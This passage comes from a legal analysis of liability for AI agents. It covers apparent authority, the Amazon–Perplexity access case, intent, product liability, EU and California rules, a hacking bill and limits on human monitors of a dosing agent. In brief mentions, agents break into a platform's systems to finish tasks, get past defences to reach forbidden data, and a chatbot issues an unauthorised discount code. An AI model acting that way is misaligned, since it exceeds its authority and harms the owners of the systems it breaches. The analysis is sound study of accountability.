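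If the customer sued, a court applying apparent authority would ask whether a reasonable person would think the business had agreed to the price. The customer had reason to doubt it, since few small businesses take 80% off just because someone keeps asking, and the code was rejected. The hour of haggling doesn't settle the question by itself, because people also haggle for hours over cars. A customer who asked once about new-customer discounts and received a working code for 10% off would have good reason to believe the business had agreed to it.

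The Hamm judges deliberately left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions. Aesthetify's chatbot had been asked neutral questions. Courts would be sensible to treat the two cases differently, because a user who keeps rewording a request until the answer changes learns very little about what the company is willing to do. The same goes for a doctor who rephrases her question until the dosing agent recommends the dose she already had in mind, because the committee authorised the agent to advise her, not to confirm her choice.

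The remedy the customer wants also matters. Damages for misrepresentation usually compensate people for losses caused by believing a false statement. The customer got the deposit back and lost little more than an hour, so these damages would probably be small. To get the goods at the lower price, the customer would need to show that the chatbot had apparent authority to make a binding contract, and that it made one. In Moffatt's case the choice of remedy hardly mattered, because the damages happened to equal the promised reduction.

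### When the user says yes and the website says no

Air Canada and Aesthetify each ran a chatbot on their own website. A shopping agent works for its user on someone else's website, and the owner may not want it there.

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to have Comet disclose that it was running an agent, a disclosure that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* reports that Amazon said it was protecting customers' accounts,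 while Perplexity suspected Amazon was protecting its advertising.

Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from Amazon's site on 9 March 2026 while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, and that it made no difference whether the users had. She followed an earlier case in which judges let Facebook withdraw another company's access regardless of what Facebook's users wanted.

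On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision. The hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges first had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing the site and that the assistant was a tool, however advanced. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using agents.

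The judges decided whose act the access was, not whether the user's permission outweighs the platform's. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves those users and whether Amazon could sue them instead. Perplexity's success may have left its customers more exposed to legal claims. The judges also limited their decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong.

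Hobbes defined acting by authority as acting with a licence from the person whose right it is, so each party can permit only what it has a right to do. A user has the right to spend her own money and can authorise an assistant to spend it for her. She has no right to use Amazon's servers in ways Amazon forbids, so she can't authorise the assistant to do that. An agent that works across several organisations therefore needs more than one permission. For example, a patient might want the dosing agent to read her records at another hospital, but her consent wouldn't oblige that hospital to give it access.

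The Hamm judges and the Ninth Circuit both treated the software as a tool, but the Hamm judges held Aesthetify responsible, while the Ninth Circuit did not hold Perplexity responsible. These outcomes are easier to reconcile if a tool's acts belong to whoever uses it. Aesthetify was using its chatbot to talk to customers, whereas Comet's users were using the assistant to shop. However, Perplexity's servers also direct where the assistant goes next, and the Hamm judges might well have regarded that as control. Goldman expects courts to examine such help closely and to treat the provider as the real actor if it helps enough, but it is not yet known how much help that would take.

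On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's further attempt to overturn the August decision (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the trial judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August decision rested heavily on which computers communicated with Amazon's, so a version of the product that worked differently could lead to a different answer.

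### What to put in writing

Several of these disputes were about matters that someone could have settled before switching the software on. An authoriser can settle them by writing a short record of what it is permitting and why. The hospital's record for the dosing agent might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the dosing agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommend antibiotic doses to doctors on the adult wards. A doctor decides on every prescription. |
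| Limits | No recommendations for children or for patients with weak kidneys. No access to another hospital's records without that hospital's permission. |
| Evidence of fitness | Results of a trial on this hospital's own patients, with error rates for each group and the version of the software tested. |
| Named owner | The medical director, who can see the agent's logs and will answer patients' questions about it. |
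| Power to revoke | The director or the pharmacist on duty can switch the agent off at once. Permission ends after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the model. |

The purpose determines which mistakes count as doing the authorised job badly. If the committee gives the purpose only as "support clinical decisions", almost anything the agent recommends will fall within its job, and the committee will have to answer for all of it. With a narrow purpose, doctors also know when they would be acting on their own authority.

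The committee needs to do more than record an agent's limits in its files. The British business had given its chatbot no authority to offer discounts, but the customer couldn't see that and the chatbot could still produce a code. Hobbes thought that people dealing with an actor should be able to ask for proof of his authority. The modern equivalent is to show the limits to whoever relies on the agent and, where possible, build them into the software. For example, if the software prevents the agent from showing a dose for a patient with weak kidneys, staff don't have to remember that limit.

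If the committee writes down the evidence, a patient's lawyer may later read that it knew the error rate and approved the agent anyway. This will tempt some organisations to keep their records vague, which is a poor strategy because courts can draw conclusions from missing evidence. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline.

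The owner needs the same powers as a director who promises to answer for the agent's errors. Naming an owner means that someone must act when the pharmacist reports a problem, but the committee still has to explain why it approved the agent.

The power to revoke an agent's authority is limited. Switching off a chatbot doesn't cancel promises that customers have already relied on, and a dismissed human agent can keep her apparent authority until customers have reason to know she was dismissed.

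An authoriser who has this power, learns of an error and keeps the agent running comes close to ratifying the error. If the pharmacist reports several high doses in March and the committee reads her report but changes nothing, the committee has in effect authorised the agent again for April.

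## How does the law find fault when the agent has no state of mind?

A committee that has read the pharmacist's report and keeps the agent running knows about the danger. This knowledge could matter a great deal in court, because many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended. Fraud generally requires a person to know that her statement is false, or not to care whether it is. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, targets people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation.

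Most serious crimes require a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, ranks four kinds of fault. Someone acts purposely if she wants to cause the harm, knowingly if she is practically certain that she will, and recklessly if she consciously ignores a serious risk of it. She acts negligently if she should have noticed the risk, even if it never crossed her mind.

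An agent that believes nothing can't act purposely, knowingly or recklessly, and perhaps nobody behind it did either. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that an agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, while the company running it doesn't know. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September that current law struggles with hacking that no human intended, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

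When an agent has no state of mind, courts can still find fault by judging the people involved against an objective standard, by treating the agent's conduct as intentional for a limited purpose, or by asking what its programmer or operator knew.

### Judging people from the outside

Judges can't see into anyone's mind, so they already judge a lot of conduct by what people do. A driver who hits a cyclist can't defend himself by saying he believed he was driving well, because the court compares his driving with a reasonable person's. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want courts to treat AI the same way. A program can't take care, so the standard of care applies to the people who design, train and use it.

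Ayres and Balkin would make designers and users liable for unreasonable conduct, even where a person acting without AI would be liable only if they acted with recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Where the law is already stricter, they would leave it alone. For example, a firm that uses software to manage clients' savings would owe those clients the same high standard of care as a human adviser. Their general principle is that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

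Ayres and Balkin defend being harder on people who use software than on people who do the same thing themselves. They argue that the law takes account of a person's state of mind partly to protect her freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state can't convict someone of making threats unless he had some awareness of how others would take his words. Otherwise people might keep quiet for fear of a mistaken prosecution. This reason doesn't apply to software, which has no freedom to protect and can't fear prosecution.

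Liability could still make the company that runs the software too cautious. If it had to pay for careless errors about politicians, it might set its chatbot to refuse all questions about political scandals, including those it would have answered correctly. Ayres and Balkin reply that a newspaper which defames someone with actual malice isn't excused because its readers wanted the story. That doesn't fully answer the concern, because the actual malice rule leaves room for honest mistakes so that true stories get published, and readers benefit from those stories whether a journalist or a program wrote them. However, under a negligence standard the company would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, so it would have less reason to block all such questions.

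### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Ayres and Balkin also suggest that courts could presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Gervais and Nay develop a similar idea at much greater length in *The Phantom Agent*. They count Ayres and Balkin among writers who simply deny that AI systems have intentions, which is a little unfair given this suggestion.

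Gervais and Nay argue that legal intention has never simply meant what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious. Companies can be guilty of crimes even though they have no minds. Two programs can also make a binding contract while their owners are asleep, and the intention comes from the owners' decision to use them for trading.

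Gervais and Nay divide the subject into three layers. Status concerns who counts as a legal person, with rights and duties. Attribution concerns the intention and responsibility a court will assign in a particular kind of case. Governance covers the institutions that manage risk and pay for harm, such as regulators and insurance. They think a court can settle questions of attribution without giving the agent any status.

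Proponents argue that this approach would not make the agent a person under another name. A court would decide the matter separately for each area of law, so an agent's conduct could count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial, and responsibility would always fall on a human being or a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court treated the videos an algorithm had chosen for a user as TikTok's own expression, without treating the algorithm as a defendant. The law has long treated animals in much the same way. The owner of a dog known to bite has to pay for the next bite, whatever the dog intended.

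Gervais and Nay give five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. The last column shows how each factor applies to the dosing agent.

| Factor | Stronger case for intention | The dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | It chooses its own means without a person directing it | Weak. It looks up results unaided, but a doctor decides |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its objective | Weak. Each recommendation is a short task |
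| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Fairly strong. Its output looks like a pharmacist's note |
| Opacity | Even its designers can't reconstruct what it did | Strong |
| Deployment context | It works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | Strong |

To support the second factor, they put agents through 50 trials in which one thing after another went wrong. The agents sometimes gave up on the task but never switched to a different objective. Under severe constraints, some changed programming language or wrote their own encryption code, though the prompts hadn't hinted at either. This is decent evidence that agents behave purposefully, and it fits what Smolin and Wilder found about belief as a pattern in behaviour.

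However, only the first two factors have much to do with intention. Opacity and a risky setting are good reasons to make someone pay, but they don't make an overdose deliberate. The dosing agent scores highly on three of the five factors, so a court that simply added them up might call the patient's injury intentional when it was an accident. That could hurt her, because many liability policies exclude harm that the insured person intended. Gervais and Nay could answer that intention in one area of law need not carry over to another, but an insurer would still argue that the exclusion applies.

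Their proposal is more convincing when an agent actually pursues a harmful course, such as by getting past a series of defences to reach data it was told not to touch. That is hard to describe as an accident, even if nobody at the company wanted it.

### Asking what the programmer knew

A third approach is to examine what the programmer knew rather than what the software appeared to intend. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

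B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies automatically on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2's program could no longer find enough orders to calculate a price, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, which its programmer had entered earlier. The exchange's software then bought ether at that price on behalf of customers who had traded with borrowed money. They paid roughly 250 times the market price, which was about 0.04 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

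Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. Under the common law rule, such a mistake voids a contract only if the seller knew about it, but no person had known about the trades when they happened. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine's argument failed because the programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when information was scarce, and had not expected to trade with anyone mistaken about the price.

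One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed, in effect preferring an objective standard to a search for the programmer's thoughts. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a serious error.

The majority's approach depends on the program being deterministic, so that it always does the same thing when given the same input. The programmer had entered the price of 10 himself, so it made sense to ask why. But nobody enters the doses that an agent built on a language model recommends, and its developers might honestly answer that they had never thought about antibiotics.

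Asking what the operator learned later is often more useful. Once the pharmacist has reported the high doses, someone at the hospital knows about them, and the hospital can no longer rely on the programmer's ignorance. But a test based only on knowledge rewards organisations that avoid finding things out. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which weakens that incentive, but a company that merely failed to read its logs through carelessness could still avoid liability.

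### A false accusation of embezzlement

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about guns. In 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The output described Walters as accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. None of this was true, and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

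Ayres and Balkin, writing while the case was pending, thought that courts should compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist, since the model doesn't research anything. The designer would have to choose training material with reasonable care, test the model, filter harmful output and deal with new problems as they appeared. Warning users would not be enough by itself. Someone who asked for the statement would have to take reasonable steps to check it before publishing it.

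In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings, he had the real complaint, and he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. She also found that OpenAI had not been negligent. Walters had argued in effect that it was careless to release a system known to produce false statements. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable however much care it took, and OpenAI had given evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, which he could not do, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

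Changing the rule about states of mind would not have won the case for Walters. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, he would not have needed to prove malice, but he would still have had to show what OpenAI should have done differently. Treating ChatGPT's output as intentional wouldn't have helped either, because malice concerns whether the speaker knew the statement was false, and none of Gervais and Nay's factors measures that. Asking what OpenAI's staff knew gives the clearest answer, since there was no evidence that anyone there knew about the accusation when Riehl received it.

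Suppose a hospital uses an agent to screen job applicants. The agent confuses a nurse with someone else and reports that she was fired from a previous job for stealing drugs. She is not a public figure. The recruiter believes the report and rejects her, so she loses the job.

An objective standard works well here. The hospital could easily have required the recruiter to check a serious accusation or ask the nurse about it, and the developer could have tested how often the agent confuses people with the same name. The nurse wouldn't need to show that anyone meant to harm her. The factors might support treating the report as intentional, but that would add little, because a private person can generally win a defamation claim by proving negligence. A test based on knowledge would protect the hospital the first time, but would protect the nurse if she complained and the agent then repeated the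 accusation to another of the hospital's recruiters.

A claimant who only wants a false statement stopped may not have to prove fault. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. As in the Hamm case about the beauty doctors, the court could make this order without finding that anyone had been careless.

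### Negligence as arithmetic

Defamation law makes claims unusually difficult because it protects speech. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her harm. The defendant's state of mind is mostly irrelevant.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula for when a precaution is worth taking. Failing to take it is negligent if

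B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely have exact figures, but the comparison is useful.

Suppose a pharmacist could spend two extra minutes checking each of the 100 patients a month who have weak kidneys. At $60 an hour, the checks would cost $200 a month. If they would prevent one serious injury every two years, and each such injury would cause $500,000 in harm, they would save about $20,800 a month on average. The hospital would be negligent not to do them, even if every committee member sincerely thought the agent was safe.

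The probability must be one the hospital could reasonably have estimated. After a careful trial on 3,000 patients, the hospital had no reason to suspect that a phrase in a dietitian's note would produce an overdose. A patient injured by that error might therefore lose a negligence claim, even though she was hurt as badly as she would have been by a foreseeable error.

### Is a recommendation a product?

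Strict product liability can help such a patient. It makes a manufacturer pay for injuries its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. When a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the injured customer doesn't have to find out who at the factory was inattentive.

Strict liability for design faults differs less from negligence than its name suggests. American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, which resembles Hand's comparison. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a complaint about an agent's recommendations will nearly always concern its design or its warnings. The patient would have to show that the developer could have built a safer dosing agent, such as one that checks the date of a kidney result.

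She would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became dangerously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable, because the information in a book is not a product. Gervais and Nay also discuss a case in which a court applied this reasoning to software that helped judges assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

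Courts have been more willing to treat chatbots sold directly to consumers as products than to treat the judges' software as one. This distinction hurts the patient's case. Her dosing agent gives information to a professional, who then decides what to do, so it is more like the judges' software or the mushroom book than a consumer chatbot. A developer whose agent only makes recommendations may therefore have a better defence than one whose agent administers the drug.

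The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, and Google, after her 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024. She alleged that he had grown increasingly attached to a chatbot designed to keep him talking, and that the company had failed to protect children. The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

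In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Gervais and Nay stress that the claims didn't depend on whether the chatbot was conscious. They also warn against reading too much into the decision, but in some footnotes they say the court found that the app's design made children emotionally dependent. The court made no such finding, because a judge at that stage has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true.

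In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish, so no court will rule on fault in this case. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind them, and no jury or appeals court considered the claims. A family that sues another chatbot company will have to argue again that a chatbot is a product, though it can cite Conway's decision in support.

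### The European answer

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 states that software, including AI systems, is a product whether or not it comes with a device. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. It doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

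The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove carelessness or intent. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. A developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

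Opacity makes these things hard to prove, and the directive addresses this more directly than Gervais and Nay's factors do. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

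The patient who lost part of her hearing would be in a much better position under these rules than under American law. She could claim against the developer for physical injury, even if nobody foresaw the error about the old kidney result. But the developer could argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless her country had excluded that defence. Showing that nobody had noticed the defect would not be enough, because the test is whether it was discoverable, regardless of what this developer knew.

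The nurse would gain nothing from the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover a lost job, a wrongly refused refund or damage to someone's reputation, unless the claimant also suffered one of the listed kinds of harm. People who lose money because of an agent's recommendation will still usually need a contract or proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made fault easier to prove by presuming a causal link in some AI cases, but later withdrew it.

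The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers. A hospital that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer, though it could become one by substantially modifying the agent and putting it back into service.

### What California's law leaves open

California has taken a narrower approach. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. Neither the developer nor the hospital could argue in a California court that it isn't liable because the agent chose the dose by itself.

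The law doesn't give anyone a new reason to sue. The patient still has to prove everything her claim requires, and the defendant can argue that someone else was at fault. The hospital could also use its trial of 3,000 patients to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. That argument relies on much the same facts as the forbidden defence, that the agent did something unexpected that nobody had told it to do. Judges will have to separate the two arguments. They could sensibly let a defendant explain what it could not have predicted, but not accept the agent's independence as a defence in itself.

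AB 316 also doesn't supply a missing state of mind. If an agent sends false statements to investors, someone suing for fraud still has to show that a person knew the statements were false or didn't care whether they were. A lawsuit that followed the OpenAI hacking incidents faces the same difficulty. According to Dickinson Wright, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer access law and other laws, and argued that the company can't escape liability by claiming that "an AI did it." AB 316 helps counter that excuse, but laws against computer intrusion generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and OpenAI could deny that anyone there knowingly broke into anything.

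### A bill about hacking

Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to change that requirement for AI agents. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after the hearing where Ohm spoke.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either.

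The rule for operators is puzzling because an agent that believes nothing can't be reckless in the usual sense. If the final wording attaches recklessness to the agent, courts will have to attribute a state of mind to software, much as Gervais and Nay propose. Hawley gave a simpler explanation in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way." Courts would then look for recklessness in a person, which they already know how to do. The difference could decide a case in which a careful company runs an agent that behaves wildly.

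The rule for developers is an objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin recommend. A developer can have "reason to know" without actually knowing. That standard is normal in a claim for damages, but the bill would also apply it to a crime, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court insisted that a guilty mind is a basic principle of criminal law and refused to drop that requirement from the crime of stealing government property. Ayres and Balkin's argument about liberty is also much weaker here, because executives, unlike programs, can go to prison. Gervais and Nay would reserve criminal law for people who knowingly expose others to a serious and unjustifiable danger, which seems a better test for imprisonment than a missed warning sign.

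The bill deals only with hacking, so it would do nothing for the hospital's patient or the rejected nurse. Another of Hawley's bills, the AI LEAD Act, would help her more. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), and she would not have to argue about the mushroom book. At the September hearing, Hawley said that AI developers should follow the same rule as every other company that makes a faulty product (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

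The AI Agent Accountability Act is not law. The senators "announced" it, according to Hawley's press release, republished by Targeted News Service, while Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal, alongside the CLAIM Act, a bill from Democratic representative Lori Trahan that would also make operators and developers liable for hacking.

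A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the senators would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will control both chambers, but they will lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto (Jones Walker, 2026, *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"*). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI, so even a bill with sponsors from both parties may not become law.

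## What can fairly be demanded of the people who monitor an agent?

The bill from Hawley and Murphy targets companies, but when an agent's recommendation injures someone, suspicion can easily fall on the employee who was supposed to check it. In the hospital, that employee is the pharmacist, and whether she deserves blame depends on what the hospital gave her to check recommendations with.

### Time, competence, information and power

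*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective monitoring. The monitor must be able to change the system's actions or their effects. She must know enough to recognize a risk and how to reduce it. She must have self-control, including the ability to keep her attention on the work. She must also want to prevent harm. By the paper's definition, a monitor is morally responsible for preventing the harm if and only if she meets the first three conditions.

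Failing the fourth condition is no excuse. If a pharmacist has everything she needs to check doses but approves them without checking because she can't be bothered, she is a bad monitor and is also to blame.

People who monitor an agent need real power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports a case from Australian aged care, where an algorithm classifies older people who need support at home and the law forbids human assessors to override it. An assessor may see that a frail woman is in the wrong class and be unable to move her. It would be absurd to blame the assessor for the classification, though she may still have a duty to report the error.

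Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask in *Keeping an Eye on AI* whether the monitor has the right information, can notice it, and interprets it correctly. In the case of the dietitian's note, even a careful pharmacist who saw only the agent's screen would have compared the dose with an outdated kidney result. She would have needed the laboratory's own dated record.

Competence helps a monitor meet the other conditions, so Sterz and colleagues don't make it a separate one. Time helps in a similar way, since a monitor with a few seconds per case can't learn enough to judge it. Sterz and colleagues also mention people who oversee driverless vehicles, a job that can be so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. The fault then lies with whoever designed the job, even if "a lack of self-control" sounds like a harsh judgment of the monitor.

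An organisation can also discourage monitors from using their formal powers. If the pharmacist must write a report every time she rejects a dose, she may let doubtful ones pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

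A monitor with enough time, training, information and power owes it to the hospital to check carefully and promptly report anything odd. If she lacks any of these, she should tell the hospital. A pharmacist who knows she doesn't have time to check doses properly, and tells nobody, is to blame for keeping quiet, which is a smaller fault than causing every error she missed.

### Two errors out of eight

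Suppose the hospital extends the agent to all its wards. These numbers are invented. The agent makes 400 recommendations a day, and 2% of them, or eight, are wrong. The pharmacist needs four minutes to check each recommendation, so she can check 120 in an eight-hour day. She chooses which ones to check at random and catches 80% of the errors among them.

On an average day she sees 30% of the eight errors, which is 2.4, and catches 1.9 of them. She misses about six. About five and a half of those are in recommendations she never opens, and only about half an error a day is in one she checks. Even if she caught every error she saw, she would catch fewer than three of the eight.

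Checking all 400 recommendations would take nearly 27 hours of work a day, which would require between three and four pharmacists. With the same 80% success rate, they would catch 6.4 errors and miss 1.6. So about four and a half of the six errors that now get through do so because the hospital employs only one pharmacist for this work. The rest would probably get past any staff of ordinary ability.

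The 80% may be too high. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 American pharmacists, who compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with pictures of the correct drug. Without AI help, they rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. But almost a quarter of the bottles in the test were wrongly filled, whereas the hospital's pharmacist sees one error in every 50 recommendations. Staying alert for errors that rare is harder, and judging a dose takes more thought than comparing pictures of pills.

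The hospital could also catch more errors without hiring anyone. Suppose 60 of the day's 400 patients have weak kidneys, and six of the eight errors concern them. If the pharmacist checks all 60 and spends the rest of her day on a random 60 of the others, she will catch about five errors instead of two. If the committee has read the developer's warning about weak kidneys and still tells her to sample at random, it is responsible for the three additional errors she misses each day. She is responsible for them if she received the warning and chose the sample herself.

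### When another check is owed

Learned Hand's formula, which weighs a precaution's cost against the harm it would prevent, also applies to a single check. Four minutes of a pharmacist's time cost $4 at the same $60 an hour as before. Suppose that one uncaught error in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, and that the injury again causes $500,000 in harm. Catching an error then prevents $500 of harm on average.

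| Check | Chance of catching an error | Average harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random dose that nobody has checked | 1.6% | $8 | $4 |
| An unchecked dose for a patient with weak kidneys | 8% | $40 | $4 |
| An unchecked dose for any other patient | About 0.5% | About $2.35 | $4 |
| A second look at a random dose she has passed | About 0.3% | About $1.60 | $4 |

If the hospital doesn't know where the errors are, every unchecked dose is worth checking, and it should hire more pharmacists. If it knows that most errors involve the 60 patients with weak kidneys, it owes those patients a daily check, which takes four hours, and the formula doesn't require checks on anyone else. Finding out where the agent makes errors can therefore save more money than it costs.

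This result depends on the assumed injury rate. If one uncaught error in 5,000 caused a serious injury, rather than one in 1,000, a random check would prevent only $1.60 of harm and wouldn't be owed, although a check on a patient with weak kidneys still would be. The table also leaves out what the hospital learns from random checks. If the pharmacist checked only patients with weak kidneys, she would be less likely to discover that the agent had started making a new kind of mistake.

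The hospital owes these checks, since it decides how many people to employ. The pharmacist doesn't become negligent by going home after eight hours.

### Why people miss errors they look at

Monitors also miss errors in cases they do examine, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how this bias operates when an AI system cites its sources. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease.

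In one study, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and judged whether the sources supported it. They could then change their original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one they abandoned.

When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. They had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which is a standard remedy for automation bias, but this didn't reliably keep them from giving up correct answers.

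Chanda and colleagues don't call this blind deference, because the physicians resisted most of the wrong advice overall. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the convincing sources at random, so the questions that came with them may have been harder. Randomised trials give firmer evidence about cause. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to half of the physicians, and that half scored significantly lower, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

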